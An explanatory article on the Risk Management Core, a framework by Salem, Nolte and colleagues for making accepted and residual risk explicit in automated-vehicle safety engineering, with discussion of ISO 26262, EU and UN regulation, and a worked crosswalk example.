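# The Risk Management Core: Marcus Nolte and colleagues on making risk explicit in automated driving

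## Why do the authors think existing standards handle risk too implicitly?

The Risk Management Core is a procedure in which engineers developing automated vehicles state how much risk a vehicle poses, how much risk is acceptable, and how far each safety measure reduces the risk toward the acceptable level. It was proposed in a 2023 preprint and then in a 2024 article in IEEE Access. Nayel Fabian Salem, the first and corresponding author, wrote it with Marcus Nolte, Robert Graubohm and Markus Maurer, all of TU Braunschweig, and with Thomas Kirschbaum of Bosch, Christian Lalitsch-Schneider of ZF (both large automotive suppliers) and Jan Reich of the Fraunhofer institute for software engineering in Kaiserslautern.

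The group developed the framework in VVM, a publicly funded German project that ran from 2019 to 2023 and sought ways to verify and validate automated vehicles for city traffic. Because several companies from the German car industry took part, the project's methods had to stay neutral on anything that affects competition. The authors therefore left manufacturers and approval authorities to fit the framework into their own processes.

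Nolte researches risk-aware motion planning at Braunschweig's Institute of Control Engineering. This is the problem of choosing a vehicle's path when information about its surroundings is uncertain. He also led a 2025 review of what regulators mean by "safety" and "risk".

Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) argue in *Risk Management Core* that the car industry's safety standards manage risk implicitly. Engineers who follow them apply prescribed measures on the understanding that these make the risk acceptable. They never have to say what the accepted risk is or what each measure contributes.

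### The basic terms and the three standards

An automated driving system performs the whole driving task while engaged. The engineering society SAE classifies such systems as Level 3 or higher. At Level 2 and below, a human supervises, and the technology counts as driver assistance. Engineers design each automated system for particular roads, speeds and weather, which together make up its operational design domain.

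In the standards, harm means injury or damage to health, and in some of them also damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the possibility that a car hits a pedestrian. This hazard stays latent until something triggers it. If an automated car fails to brake properly near a pedestrian, the hazard becomes a hazardous event. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) use this example in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* to break the probability of harm into three factors: how often faulty behavior arises, how long the vehicle operates in situations where that behavior could hurt someone, and how likely it is that somebody can still control the event. Risk combines this probability with the severity of the harm. Safety is the absence of *unreasonable* risk, so calling a vehicle safe requires some idea of how much risk is unreasonable.

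Three standards matter for the argument. IEC 61508 is the general standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems across industries. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles and deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a steering controller that breaks down. But a car can also hurt people when every component works as designed. A camera may miss a cyclist in fog, or the specification may leave out a situation that later occurs on the road. ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality, covers these "functional insufficiencies". For evaluating risk, however, it mostly refers back to ISO 26262, so the authors mostly criticize ISO 26262.

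### From three classes to a list of measures

The ISO 26262 procedure starts with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers work out which malfunctions a vehicle function could have and combine each resulting hazard with an operational situation, for instance a total loss of braking on a busy town street. Then they sort each of these hazardous events into three classes:

- Severity, from S1 to S3, grades the injuries. S3 covers life-threatening injuries with uncertain survival, and deaths.
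- Exposure, from E1 to E4, grades how often the vehicle is in the situation.
- Controllability, from C1 to C3, grades how well the driver or other people involved can still avert the harm. C3 is for events that are hard or impossible to control.

A table in the standard converts the three classes into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which runs from A (least demanding) to D. The table is equivalent to adding up the class numbers. A sum of ten, from S3, E4 and C3, gives ASIL D. Nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A, and below that ordinary quality management is enough. The loss of braking in town would be rated ASIL D.

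Next, the engineers write a top-level requirement for the event, called a safety goal, such as "prevent unintended loss of braking", and attach the ASIL to it. For each ASIL, ISO 26262 specifies requirements for the organization and the development process, along with metrics for the hardware. Under the standard, a team that meets them has dealt with the risk.

Salem and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 states neither the accepted risk that underlies the ASILs nor how much the measures have to reduce risk. Readers have to trust that the measures for ASIL C, for example, bring an ASIL C risk down to a reasonable level. The addition rule also contains an unstated judgment about how to weigh deaths against injuries. It assigns the same level to a possibly fatal event in a fairly common situation (S3, E3) and an event with severe but survivable injuries in a very common one (S2, E4), if both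 are equally hard to control. Whoever drew up the table made that judgment, and an engineer can look up the result without ever seeing it.

### Risk reduction and integrity

Under IEC 61508, engineers instead begin with the risk that the equipment poses by itself, compare it with a tolerable risk, and specify safety functions to reduce it to that level. The standard separately defines safety integrity as the probability that a safety function performs as specified under the stated conditions and for the stated time.

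Suppose a vehicle without emergency braking would have 100 collisions, and an emergency brake that always works would prevent 90 of them. If the brake works 99 times out of 100, it prevents about 89, and 11 collisions remain. Making it perfectly reliable would prevent roughly one more. The other ten would still happen because the brake cannot prevent them even when it works perfectly. ISO 26262 uses a single ASIL to represent both how reliably the brake works and how many collisions it prevents when it does, so a team can meet every requirement for a high level without ever working out the second figure.

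The authors rely on a 2022 article in which D. Fowler compared transport safety standards with IEC 61508. Fowler found that the transport standards concentrate on the reliability of safety-related systems and neglect how much those systems reduce risk. The article deals mainly with railways and air traffic management, so the authors themselves extend its argument to cars. They support this extension with a reading of ISO 26262 that concentrates on the vocabulary (Part 1) and the concept phase (Part 3), where the ASIL originates. IEC 61508 has a shortcoming too, because it states the need for risk acceptance criteria only in an informative annex, which is not binding. Among automotive standards, ISO 21448 makes such criteria mandatory, but according to the authors it offers no guidance on how to show explicitly that unreasonable risk is absent.

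### What changes when the driver leaves

Nolte and colleagues say the ISO 26262 approach has worked so far for conventional cars and driver assistance because the human driver's abilities serve as a stand-in for the accepted risk. This holds as long as the driver can overrule an assistance system, or the system steps in only where a human could no longer control the car anyway. With a competent driver at the wheel, nobody had to put a number on "reasonable" risk. Industry codes of practice covered the rest, because years of experience had shown which measures were adequate.

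An automated driving system has no supervising driver to correct it, so its own behavior has to provide the safety that used to depend on the driver's competence. Engineers also lack the experience to know which measures are enough, since no set of measures has yet proved sufficient for such systems. Without a reference for the accepted risk or a trusted list of measures, the authors conclude, engineers have to estimate the risk, state the acceptable level and work out the reduction needed to reach it, all steps that the standards let them leave implicit.

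They also draw on Baruch Fischhoff, a scholar of risk communication, who holds that exposing conflicts is desirable if people are to manage risk well, and on the transport researcher Noah Goodall. Goodall argues for risk management as an alternative to trolley problems, the thought experiments in which a vehicle must choose its victim. When rules conflict in such a case, they only make the conflict evident, whereas comparing risks always yields a recommended action, and others can inspect and adjust the weights behind it.

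Salem and colleagues make a conceptual argument based on what the standards omit. They do not present an automated vehicle that complied with ISO 26262 but was still unreasonably risky, so they say only that applying the current standards alone "could potentially not be sufficient" for acceptance. They also expect explicit derivations to become less necessary once the industry has established best practices for automated driving. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) makes the related point that manufacturers can no longer justify a release by compiling the documents that the standards require, as they could with driver assistance.

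The authors divide the task of managing an automated vehicle's risk into five challenges:

- C1: define valid risk acceptance criteria.
- C2: analyze the risk that the vehicle introduces.
- C3: specify measures that bring this risk into line with the criteria.
- C4: validate the measures in open traffic, before and after deployment.
- C5: communicate the risk management to everyone with a stake in it, such as approval authorities.

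The article addresses only C2 and C3. It leaves C4 and most of C5 to later work, and it puts C1 out of scope because acceptance criteria require negotiation across society. Candidate criteria mentioned in ISO 21448 include making risk as low as reasonably practicable and minimum endogenous mortality, which ties the risk from a new technology to the lowest natural death rate in the population. A German ethics commission proposed a positive risk balance in 2017, meaning less harm than human driving causes. The authors consider it an open question how these criteria apply to automated driving and how they relate to one another. But the framework needs an accepted risk as an input, so its use depends largely on whether someone has supplied one.

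### Have regulators defined unreasonable risk?

Nolte and colleagues write in their abstract that the unreasonable level of risk "is not yet concisely defined", which is too strong if taken literally. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable transport services and situations within the operational design domain. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems, uses a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle" as its benchmark. Nolte and colleagues attribute this wording to both regulations, but the EU regulation mentions competent and careful driving only in an annex, not in its definition. The annex lists it among the data that manufacturers should take into account where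 available.

The difference matters because accident statistics include drunk and tired drivers, so a system can do better than that population while doing worse than an attentive driver.

The same annex lets the manufacturer define the acceptance criteria. A footnote gives an indicative value of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, and allows other metrics and methods. In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, the guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) stress that the figure is only an example. The regulation prescribes no specific criterion, metric or approach, and a manufacturer's criteria may even be qualitative. The manufacturer also picks the comparison, such as taxis for a robotaxi or buses for a shuttle, and must justify the choice. Expert judgment may fill in where data are too coarse. Ciuffo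 and colleagues warn that aggregate accident data do not clearly separate competent and careful drivers from the rest, and suggest that a manufacturer could compensate with a stricter threshold.

Even the indicative number would be hard to use as a test. A manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death to show, by driving alone and with 95 percent confidence, that a system stays below 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) likewise finds that real-world driving targets become infeasible if engineers derive them for higher automation levels as they do for Level 2.

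The authors' premise therefore holds in a narrower form. Regulators have said that automated driving must not be riskier than human driving, but they have left open how to measure that and, in part, which human drivers to use for comparison. This supports the article's argument quite well, because a manufacturer who must set criteria and then show that the remaining risk meets them gets little help from a standard that quantifies neither.

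The 2025 review finds a worse situation in German law. (It is not an independent check on the article, because Nolte, Salem, Graubohm and Maurer co-wrote both.) None of the UN, EU, German and British texts it examines properly defines "safety" or "risk", but the UN and EU rules at least consistently use a relative notion, in which some risk always remains. The German ordinance on autonomous vehicles, the AFGBV, mixes this notion with an absolute one. One paragraph requires that operation not endanger life and limb at all, and another requires authorities to revoke a permit if such hazards "cannot be ruled out". No vehicle in public traffic can literally meet these requirements, and one that tried would have to drive so cautiously that it would be of little use.

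Elsewhere the ordinance does allow for residual risk, but it sets two different benchmarks. To have an operational design domain approved, a manufacturer must show that the vehicle does not significantly endanger people beyond the general risk typical of local traffic. Nolte and colleagues read this as "statistically as good as" human drivers. An annex on test cases, however, calls for evidence that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. A system exactly as safe as local drivers would meet only the first benchmark. Nolte and colleagues prefer the UK's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, which refers to an "acceptably safe standard" and requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, though the act still lacked implementing rules at the time.

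The EU amended its act in March 2026 through the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), but left the definition of unreasonable risk and the clause on acceptance criteria unchanged. The amendment adds an annex on automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h, for which the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. The annex also requires the parking system to avoid *all* collisions with anyone or anything in its path, which is close to the absolute notion of safety that the review criticizes in German law.

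The UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate that a system poses no unreasonable risk, and that it must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft relied mainly on what engineers call a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that any residual risk stays below the unreasonable level. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month. But a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the contracting states six months to object to the part that will become UN Regulation 185, so that part was not yet in force in early December 2026.

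How to apply the human benchmark was still under discussion while these rules were being developed. In May, the UK proposed in its *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) that manufacturers explain how they determine the level of a competent and careful driver. The proposal allows different methods, such as modeling a reference driver or starting from the behavior manufacturers expect of the vehicle.

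## How does the Risk Management Core represent and reduce risk?

Engineers use the Risk Management Core, which Salem and colleagues call a process framework, while they develop an automated vehicle and again once it is in service. They use it to log hazards, estimate their risk, and write requirements for measures that reduce the risk to the accepted level. Unlike the methods other researchers have proposed for estimating risk on the road, it does not run inside a moving car. Salem and colleagues do not claim that it suits every stage of development or every organization.

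### Thirteen requirements from existing standards

The authors first collected what standards already demand of risk management. Besides ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and IEC 61508, they used ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, and ISO/IEC Guide 51, which contains guidelines for people who draft safety standards. This gave them 13 requirements, which fall into five tasks:

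| Task | Number of requirements | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Identify hazards and hazardous events | 2 | ISO 26262, UL 4600 |
| Estimate risk from the probability and severity of harm | 4 | ISO 26262 |
| Set acceptance criteria and compare the risk with them | 2 | IEC 61508, ISO 21448, Guide 51 |
| Specify safety goals and measures, and assess what they achieve | 4 | IEC 61508, ISO 26262 |
| Keep a hazard log | 1 | UL 4600 |

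Most of this would be familiar to anyone who has worked with ISO 26262. The main difference is that engineers have to assess how much risk a measure removes separately from how reliably it does so, whereas the ASIL merges the two. Acceptance criteria also have to respect the moral concepts of society in the target market, which implies that a manufacturer could need different criteria for different countries.

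Nolte and colleagues end their article by checking the framework against the same 13 requirements. They find that it meets them, though they concede that an incomplete set of scenarios will leave some hazardous events undiscovered. Because they built the framework from these requirements, the check provides little evidence about whether the procedure makes vehicles safer. It does show that the framework fits existing practice. For example, a company that works to ISO 26262 could keep its safety goals, which the framework retains for compatibility even though IEC 61508 has no such concept.

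### From hazard source to risk

The standards use overlapping vocabularies, so Nolte and colleagues built an ontology, a map of the concepts and the relations between them. It centers on a causal chain that runs from hazard source to hazard, hazardous event, harm and risk. A hazard source is anything that can make a vehicle behave dangerously, such as a broken component or a gap in its specification. Nolte and colleagues also list security attacks and mechanical failures as hazard sources, but the Risk Management Core does not explicitly account for attacks.

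The Risk Management Core links hazards to use cases and hazardous events to scenarios. A use case such as turning right at a junction covers many scenarios, each describing how one situation unfolds over time. A single hazard, such as the car hitting a cyclist while turning, can therefore lead to many hazardous events. One occurs in a scenario where the cyclist rides up on the right just as the car starts to turn, and another in a scenario where the cyclist comes out from behind a hedge. Engineers can estimate the risk of each event or of all of them together.

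The ontology also includes "agents". ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and objectives have to belong to somebody. ISO 31000 is mostly concerned with the objectives of organizations. Nolte and colleagues instead treat individual participants in road traffic as agents, including pedestrians and the automated vehicle. They distinguish the vehicle from the "system of interest", which is whatever the engineers are developing. That could be a single subsystem, such as the one that perceives the surroundings, or it could extend beyond the vehicle, as when a valet parking system relies on equipment in the car park.

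Salem and colleagues leave the meaning of harm open because stakeholders may understand it differently. In their later review, Nolte and colleagues extend harm from physical injury to violations of stakeholders' values, including physical well-being, mobility and legality. On this view, a car that brakes for every ambiguous shadow also does harm, because it reduces its passengers' mobility. The safety researchers Philip Koopman and William Widen had proposed the broader term "loss", which covers injured animals and negative effects on society. Nolte and colleagues object that this term mostly describes the effects of harm rather than the harm itself. Their own definition makes the engineers' task harder, however, because the risks of injury and lost mobility have no common unit.

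The last important concept is target behavior, which is what engineers specify the vehicle should do. A system can carry risk even when it behaves exactly as specified. For example, a specification might let a car pass a row of parked vehicles at the speed limit. If a child runs out between two of them, too close for the car to stop, the car can hit the child even though its sensors and brakes work and it follows its specification. The engineers can make the car drive more slowly there, but they cannot foresee every situation in open traffic, and some risk will remain at any useful speed. The ontology therefore lists target behavior as one possible source of residual risk.

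### One pass through the loop

Before they start, engineers need to know the hazard sources, which they can learn from accident databases or experts. They also need acceptance criteria that are valid for the operational design domain. Finally, they need a scenario catalog, which lists the traffic situations whose risk they will manage, ideally with probabilities.

The first step is risk analysis. Engineers can fill the hazard log with an initial set of hazards, and the harm each could cause, from accident records and expert knowledge alone, before anyone knows much about the vehicle's technology. They then search the scenario catalog for circumstances in which a known hazard could turn into a hazardous event. They record these events too, along with what they have done about them. The log shows which hazards the team has already dealt with acceptably, and other engineers later use it as a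 common baseline when they assess the technical design or the software.

In the Risk Management Core, engineers estimate risk instead of only assigning a countermeasure to each hazard. Countermeasures alone would prove safety only if they prevented every hazardous event in every scenario, known and unknown, which is impossible in open traffic. Estimating risk lets engineers accept that some events will still happen and work out how often they happen and how much damage they do. Engineers can still use severity, exposure and controllability as parameters. ISO 26262 goes straight from these to an ASIL, but here engineers first derive a risk from them, either as a class or as a number on a continuous scale.

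They need this figure for both the initial risk, which is the risk without safety measures, and the residual risk, which remains with the measures in place. In the second step, risk evaluation, they compare the residual risk with the accepted risk. If the residual risk is low enough, they can start writing the argument for the vehicle's safety. If it is too high, the difference is how much more risk they have to remove.

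The third step is risk treatment. Engineers write safety goals that state the required risk reduction and the required integrity, then specify measures to achieve them. Measures can make harm less likely, for example by improving the detection of cyclists, or less severe, for example by lowering the speed. The engineers then repeat the process, because only a new evaluation can show whether the measures worked and whether they introduced new dangers.

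The cycle continues after the vehicle goes on sale. If monitoring reveals an unsafe scenario that the catalog lacks, the engineers can add it in the next iteration. All three inputs need such updates for the results to stay valid. Until a missing scenario is added, it contributes nothing to the estimated risk, however dangerous it is on the road, so the comparison covers only known risk. Nolte and colleagues expect a systematic process to make such gaps easier to find, but they place the risk from incomplete inputs outside the scope of the article.

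### Comparing different kinds of risk

Risk evaluation is complicated because there are different kinds of risk, and the criteria for judging them may refer to deaths per year, severe accidents per year or a generally positive balance. The Risk Management Core therefore includes a step called risk modeling, in which engineers assign each risk to the criteria that apply to it, weigh different kinds of risk against one another, and compare the result with the level considered unreasonable. Several criteria can apply to the same risk, so engineers may have to evaluate it more than once.

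Suppose an automated shuttle prevents some deaths among its passengers but causes additional minor injuries among cyclists. Somebody has to decide how many injuries would outweigh one death, or whether such a trade is permissible. The article contains no weights and no method for choosing them, and Nolte and colleagues say that they "only outlined" this step. Yet much of the framework's purpose depends on it. A talk from the VVM project, which TRB's *VV Methods Germany Project* (2023) summarizes, presented the Risk Management Core as a way to align a system's risk with social expectations, and those expectations would have to be taken into account when weighing different kinds of risk.

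German ethics guidance sets some limits on this weighing. *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) prohibits any distinction by age, gender or physical or mental constitution in unavoidable accidents, and forbids offsetting victims against one another. Maurer, a co-author of the Risk Management Core, had addressed the commission as an outside expert. Salem and colleagues conclude that engineers may not base risk assessment on dilemma situations, in which a vehicle has to choose whom to hit.

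The ban does not cover every comparison of casualties, since under the same rule general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Nobody knows who the victims will be when engineers write the software, so everyone has an interest in the lower risk. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers the risk for everyone but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. It refuses to conclude from this that a vehicle may sacrifice one person to save several. Its members could not agree on emergencies in which several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many of them the vehicle can save.

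So the Risk Management Core can compare statistical risks without breaking the rule. If the rule forbade such comparisons, the commission's own demand for a positive risk balance would make no sense. But the commission's justification also requires the programming to reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure". A fleet that lowers total deaths while making walking more dangerous would fail this test. To check for this, engineers would need separate risk estimates for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicle occupants, which the framework allows but does not require.

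### The risk budget

For risk treatment, the authors rely on a diagram by Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*. The diagram does not appear in IEC 61508 itself, but Fowler argues that it follows from the standard's principles. It divides the effect of a safety function into three parts. The maximum reduction is what the function would achieve if it never failed. Some of this is lost whenever the function fails to act. The function can also act wrongly, as when an emergency brake mistakes a shadow for a person and the car behind runs into the back of the vehicle. This creates a new risk that did not exist before. The actual reduction is therefore:

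actual reduction = maximum reduction − loss from failures to act − new risk from wrong actions

In an invented example, the initial risk is 100 units and the tolerable risk is 4. If the safety function worked perfectly, it would reduce the risk by 99 units, to 1. If it works 98 percent of the time, it loses 2 percent of that reduction, or 1.98 units, and the remaining risk is 2.98. Its wrong actions add 0.5, so the residual risk is 3.48, just below the tolerable 4.

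A less effective function might leave 3 units of risk even if it never failed. If it still worked 98 percent of the time and its wrong actions still added 0.5, the residual risk would be 5.44, which is too much. It would have to work about 99.5 percent of the time, compared with about 97.5 percent in the previous example. Engineers who studied only the function's failures could not know which target they needed. Fowler's central conclusion is that they first have to work out what the function achieves when nothing fails. Salem and colleagues tie the required integrity to the initial risk, but that is 100 in both examples, so engineers also need to know the tolerable risk, the maximum reduction and the harm from wrong actions.

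They will rarely know all of this early in development. As a practical solution, Fowler combines every reason why the function might not prevent harm into a single target. In the example, at most 4 of the 100 units may remain, so the function may fall short in at most 4 percent of cases, whether because it is ineffective, inactive or wrong. IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels. For functions that are seldom needed, 4 percent falls into the lowest level, which spans 1 to 10 percent. For functions in frequent or constant use, the levels are based on dangerous failures per hour instead. Fowler's single target merges effectiveness and reliability again, which Salem and colleagues criticize in the ASIL, but here anyone can see the tolerable risk from which the target is derived.

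The initial risk is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. Fowler notes that this can be quite difficult, especially in transport, and that IEC 61508 lets engineers set a tolerable frequency for the hazardous event instead. Automated driving also makes the initial risk hard to define. In Fowler's example of a busy road that people need to cross, the traffic is the hazardous equipment, the drivers' habit of avoiding collisions is part of the existing control system, and a signal-controlled crossing or a footbridge would be the added safety measure. In an automated car, software takes over the driver's part. Slowing down for people is already much of what that software does, so nobody could sensibly assess the car with all of its harm-avoiding behavior removed.

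Salem and colleagues describe the initial risk as the result of the first iteration and the actual risk as the result of later ones. This suggests that the behavior the engineers specified first is a workable starting point for measuring risk reduction. But a careless first specification would produce a high initial risk and make the later reduction look impressive, so the residual risk is what matters for judging the vehicle.

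### From the estimates to a safety case

Once the residual risk is low enough, the manufacturer still has to convince others of this, above all the approval authority. ISO 26262 accepts a safety case as a way of compiling the results of development, but Salem and colleagues argue that a justifiable approval decision on an automated vehicle requires one. The safety case's main claim would be that the actual risk is below the unreasonable level throughout the operational design domain.

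Nolte and colleagues adopt a two-part structure from *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues. The primary argument shows how the hazard log, the risk estimates and the measures support the main claim. A separate confidence argument gives reasons to trust them. Hawkins and colleagues found that people who mix the two tend to include anything that might bear on safety. The combined argument is then long and unfocused, and reviewers overlook its weak points.

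In their example of a hazard list, the primary argument might be that a system is acceptably safe because its developers have mitigated every hazard on the list. This convinces only if the list is right. The separate confidence argument therefore has to give the reasons for trusting the list, identify the gaps in what the developers know, and explain why the remaining gaps are too small to matter. Hawkins and colleagues call such gaps "assurance deficits" and point out that the missing information may include evidence against the safety claim.

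The Risk Management Core relies heavily on this second argument. Salem and colleagues mention that estimates of initial risk are not entirely objective, because safety engineers differ in experience and in their knowledge of the system. In the invented example, if the true initial risk were 120 instead of 100 and the function still removed the same share, the residual risk would rise from 3.48 to about 4.08. The vehicle would then miss the criterion it had seemed to meet. An incomplete scenario catalog could have the same effect. Hawkins and colleagues keep the confidence argument qualitative and leave quantifying it to others. So even when the residual risk and the criterion look precise, comparing them can depend on a judgment about whether the estimates are good enough.

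*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper by members of the Braunschweig group, develops this part of the process. Loba and colleagues worked with the truck maker MAN and the testing company TÜV SÜD on how to structure a safety argument for automated vehicles. They add a "soundness argument" that describes how the team dealt with uncertainty in the safety argument as a whole, for instance through independent reviews or deliberate attempts to refute its claims. The argument counts as sound when experts in the field judge that the team has sufficiently reduced the remaining uncertainty. Loba and colleagues also use separate arguments for risk, adherence to standards and adherence to the law.

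## What does the authors' crosswalk example show?

Salem and colleagues try out the Risk Management Core on one task, writing a behavior specification, which describes what an automated car should do in given traffic situations. They chose this task because ISO 21448 has general guidelines for finding weak performance but, according to the authors, no method for finding what a specification lacks.

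### Danger inside and outside the specification

The method defines target behavior (T) as everything the car does when it follows its specification, and hazardous behavior (H) as behavior that leads to hazardous events. Where these two sets overlap (T ∩ H), the car follows its specification but is still dangerous, as when it passes a row of parked cars too fast to stop for a child. The rest of H (H \ T) contains dangerous departures from the specification, such as driving on because the cameras missed someone.

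A function f assigns an amount of risk to each of these. In iteration 1, engineers assume that the car behaves exactly as specified and estimate f(T ∩ H). If this exceeds the accepted risk, they write safety goals and then what the authors call behavioral safety requirements, which change what the car should do in a particular scenario. (A functional safety requirement under ISO 26262 covers a system in its whole operating environment.) Because the engineers consider only behavior at this stage, they may ask for something that no sensor can deliver or that costs too much. They can then look for another measure, such as removing certain roads from the operational design domain. They add the chosen measures to the specification and analyze the risk again.

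Once the risk of the target behavior is acceptable, iteration 2 begins. Engineers now look for conditions that could make the car deviate from its specification and estimate the risk of those deviations. They can stop when

f(T ∩ H) + f(H \ T) < accepted risk

If safety mechanisms add new risk, engineers return to iteration 1 to analyze it. The authors use single numbers here only to illustrate the comparison and acknowledge that real risks may have several dimensions.

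Because the risks are summed, the target behavior can leave almost no room for deviations, a consequence that Nolte and colleagues do not spell out. Iteration 1 compares the risk of the target behavior with the *whole* accepted risk. If the accepted risk is 4 units and the specified behavior carries 3.9, iteration 1 ends successfully, but only 0.1 units are left for all missed detections and late reactions. A team that cannot reduce the risk from these deviations to 0.1 units has to return to the specification and make the car more cautious. It would do better to reserve part of the accepted risk for deviations from the start, though the method has no rule for how much.

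### A pedestrian beside the crosswalk

In the example, an automated car approaches a T-junction in a city. There is a crosswalk before the junction, with the usual markings and signs, and a pedestrian wants to cross. The authors write the target behavior as facts and if-then rules, using the Phenomenon-Signal Model, a notation that Salem and Reich had helped to develop. They derive the rules from the crosswalk section of the German traffic code:

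- If there is a crosswalk marking and a crosswalk sign, the crosswalk is valid.
- If a pedestrian is near the crosswalk, the pedestrian intends to use it.
- If a pedestrian intends to use the crosswalk and the car is approaching it, the car stops at the crosswalk.

The hazard log has a single entry, a collision that injures a vulnerable road user at a pedestrian crossing. The authors find nothing hazardous in the rules as long as the pedestrian walks on the crosswalk. They then have the pedestrian cross between the car and the crosswalk instead. The pedestrian does not count as near the crosswalk, so the car infers no intention to cross, keeps to its target speed and may hit the pedestrian. Every component has worked and the car has obeyed every rule, so the event falls in T ∩ H.

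Careless pedestrians are common enough to belong in a specification. *Zebra Crossing* (Reichenbach, 2013), an editorial in an automotive engineering magazine, reports 5,362 accidents on German zebra crossings in 2011. Pedestrians were not at fault in 59 percent of cases, so they may have shared the blame in the rest. But the gap in the example is easy to find, and any real specification would presumably also require the car to brake for a person in its lane, with or without a crosswalk nearby. The example shows how varying a scenario can expose a missing rule, but it gives little idea of how well the technique would work on a specification with thousands of rules, where omissions are less obvious.

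### The vans and Berlin's drivers

The authors assign numbers to this event to show what a risk assessment could look like, but they say they "do not attempt to provide a valid risk quantification".

Nolte and colleagues imagine a fleet of 1,000 electric vans carrying passengers around Berlin, 22 hours a day and 365 days a year. Each van has three near misses with pedestrians at crosswalks per year, and one in every 3,000 ends in a fatal collision, so the fleet has one fatal collision a year. They also assume that once the hazardous event occurs, nobody involved can avert the harm. Because 50 km/h is the usual speed limit where Germany permits crosswalks, they rate the severity as S3, the highest class in ISO 26262.

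The authors use a positive risk balance as the only criterion for accepted risk, so the vans must pose less risk than human drivers. An insurers' study recorded one fatal pedestrian accident at Berlin crosswalks from 2006 to 2011. The authors divide the city's annual mileage by an average speed of 24 km/h to get the hours people spend driving there each year.

| | Vans (assumed) | Human drivers in Berlin |
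|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian deaths at crosswalks per year | 1 | 1/6 |
| Driving hours per year | about 8 × 10⁶ | about 3.59 × 10⁸ |
| Deaths per driving hour | about 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | about 4.64 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The vans fail, and the authors conclude that the specification needs further measures. They do not calculate the size of the gap, but dividing the fleet's rate of crosswalk deaths per hour of driving by that of Berlin's drivers gives about 270. The fleet drives roughly a forty-fifth as many hours but kills six times as many people at crosswalks each year.

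The example is not evidence about real automated vans, because its result depends on assumed figures for near misses and for the share of them that are fatal. The authors give no source for either figure. If one near miss in 800,000 were fatal instead of one in 3,000, the same fleet would roughly match the human drivers.

The calculation also contains what is almost certainly a misprint. Salem and colleagues give the annual mileage on Berlin's city roads as 8.623 × 10⁶ km. At 24 km/h that comes to about 359,000 hours, a thousandth of the figure they print, which requires 8.623 × 10⁹ km. If someone used the printed mileage, human drivers would appear to cause 4.64 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, nearly four times the rate of the vans, and the vans would pass.

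Official figures show which number is right. In its reply to a parliamentary question (Kapek, 2025, *Wann erkennt der Senat den Bedeutungsverlust des KfZ-Verkehrs in Berlin endlich an?*), the Berlin senate reports 10.46 billion vehicle-kilometers for 2019, a total that seems to include motorways. It also reports 1.206 million registered cars. With the misprinted mileage, each car would travel about seven kilometers a year.

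The authors' figures for mileage, speed and deaths come from different years, but this hardly affects the result. According to the senate's reply to Kapek, traffic on Berlin's city streets was only about 5 percent lower in 2019 than in 2009.

An advantage of the authors' approach is that a reader can find such an error. If the authors had only looked up an ASIL, the reader would have had no mileage to check and no human death rate to dispute.

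### How much can one death show?

The human baseline depends on one recorded death, and the authors give no margin of error for it. If such deaths occur independently and at a steady rate, one death in six years gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per driving hour. The vans' assumed rate is nearly 50 times the top of this range, so the verdict does not change. The required improvement is much less certain and could be anywhere from about 50-fold to more than 10,000-fold.

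One death may also be too low a count for the whole city. *Zebra Crossing* lists 31 accidents with pedestrian deaths on German zebra crossings in 2011. Berlin has about 4 percent of the country's population, so its proportional share would be seven or eight such accidents in six years. The city may have fewer zebra crossings than other places, it may have been lucky, or the count may be incomplete. The editorial describes a six-year study in which the German insurers' accident researchers examined 400 crossings, and the authors took their figure of one death from a report that the same organization published in 2013. If this is the same study, and it covered only some of Berlin's crosswalks, the authors have divided the deaths at a sample of crosswalks by the driving hours of the entire city. With eight deaths instead of one, the gap between the vans and the human drivers would shrink from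 about 270-fold to about 34-fold.

The baseline may also cover different accidents from the one in the example. The pedestrian is hit *in front of* the crosswalk, and crosswalk accident statistics may not include people who cross a few meters away. For a fair comparison, engineers would have to check how the police record such cases.

Even a perfectly known limit would be impractical to verify on the road. To show with 95 percent confidence that the vans stay below 4.64 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour, the operator would need about 6.5 billion hours of driving without a death at a crosswalk, which would take this fleet about 800 years. Verifying the limit for this single event would take more than 200 times as many hours as verifying the EU's indicative value for all driving.

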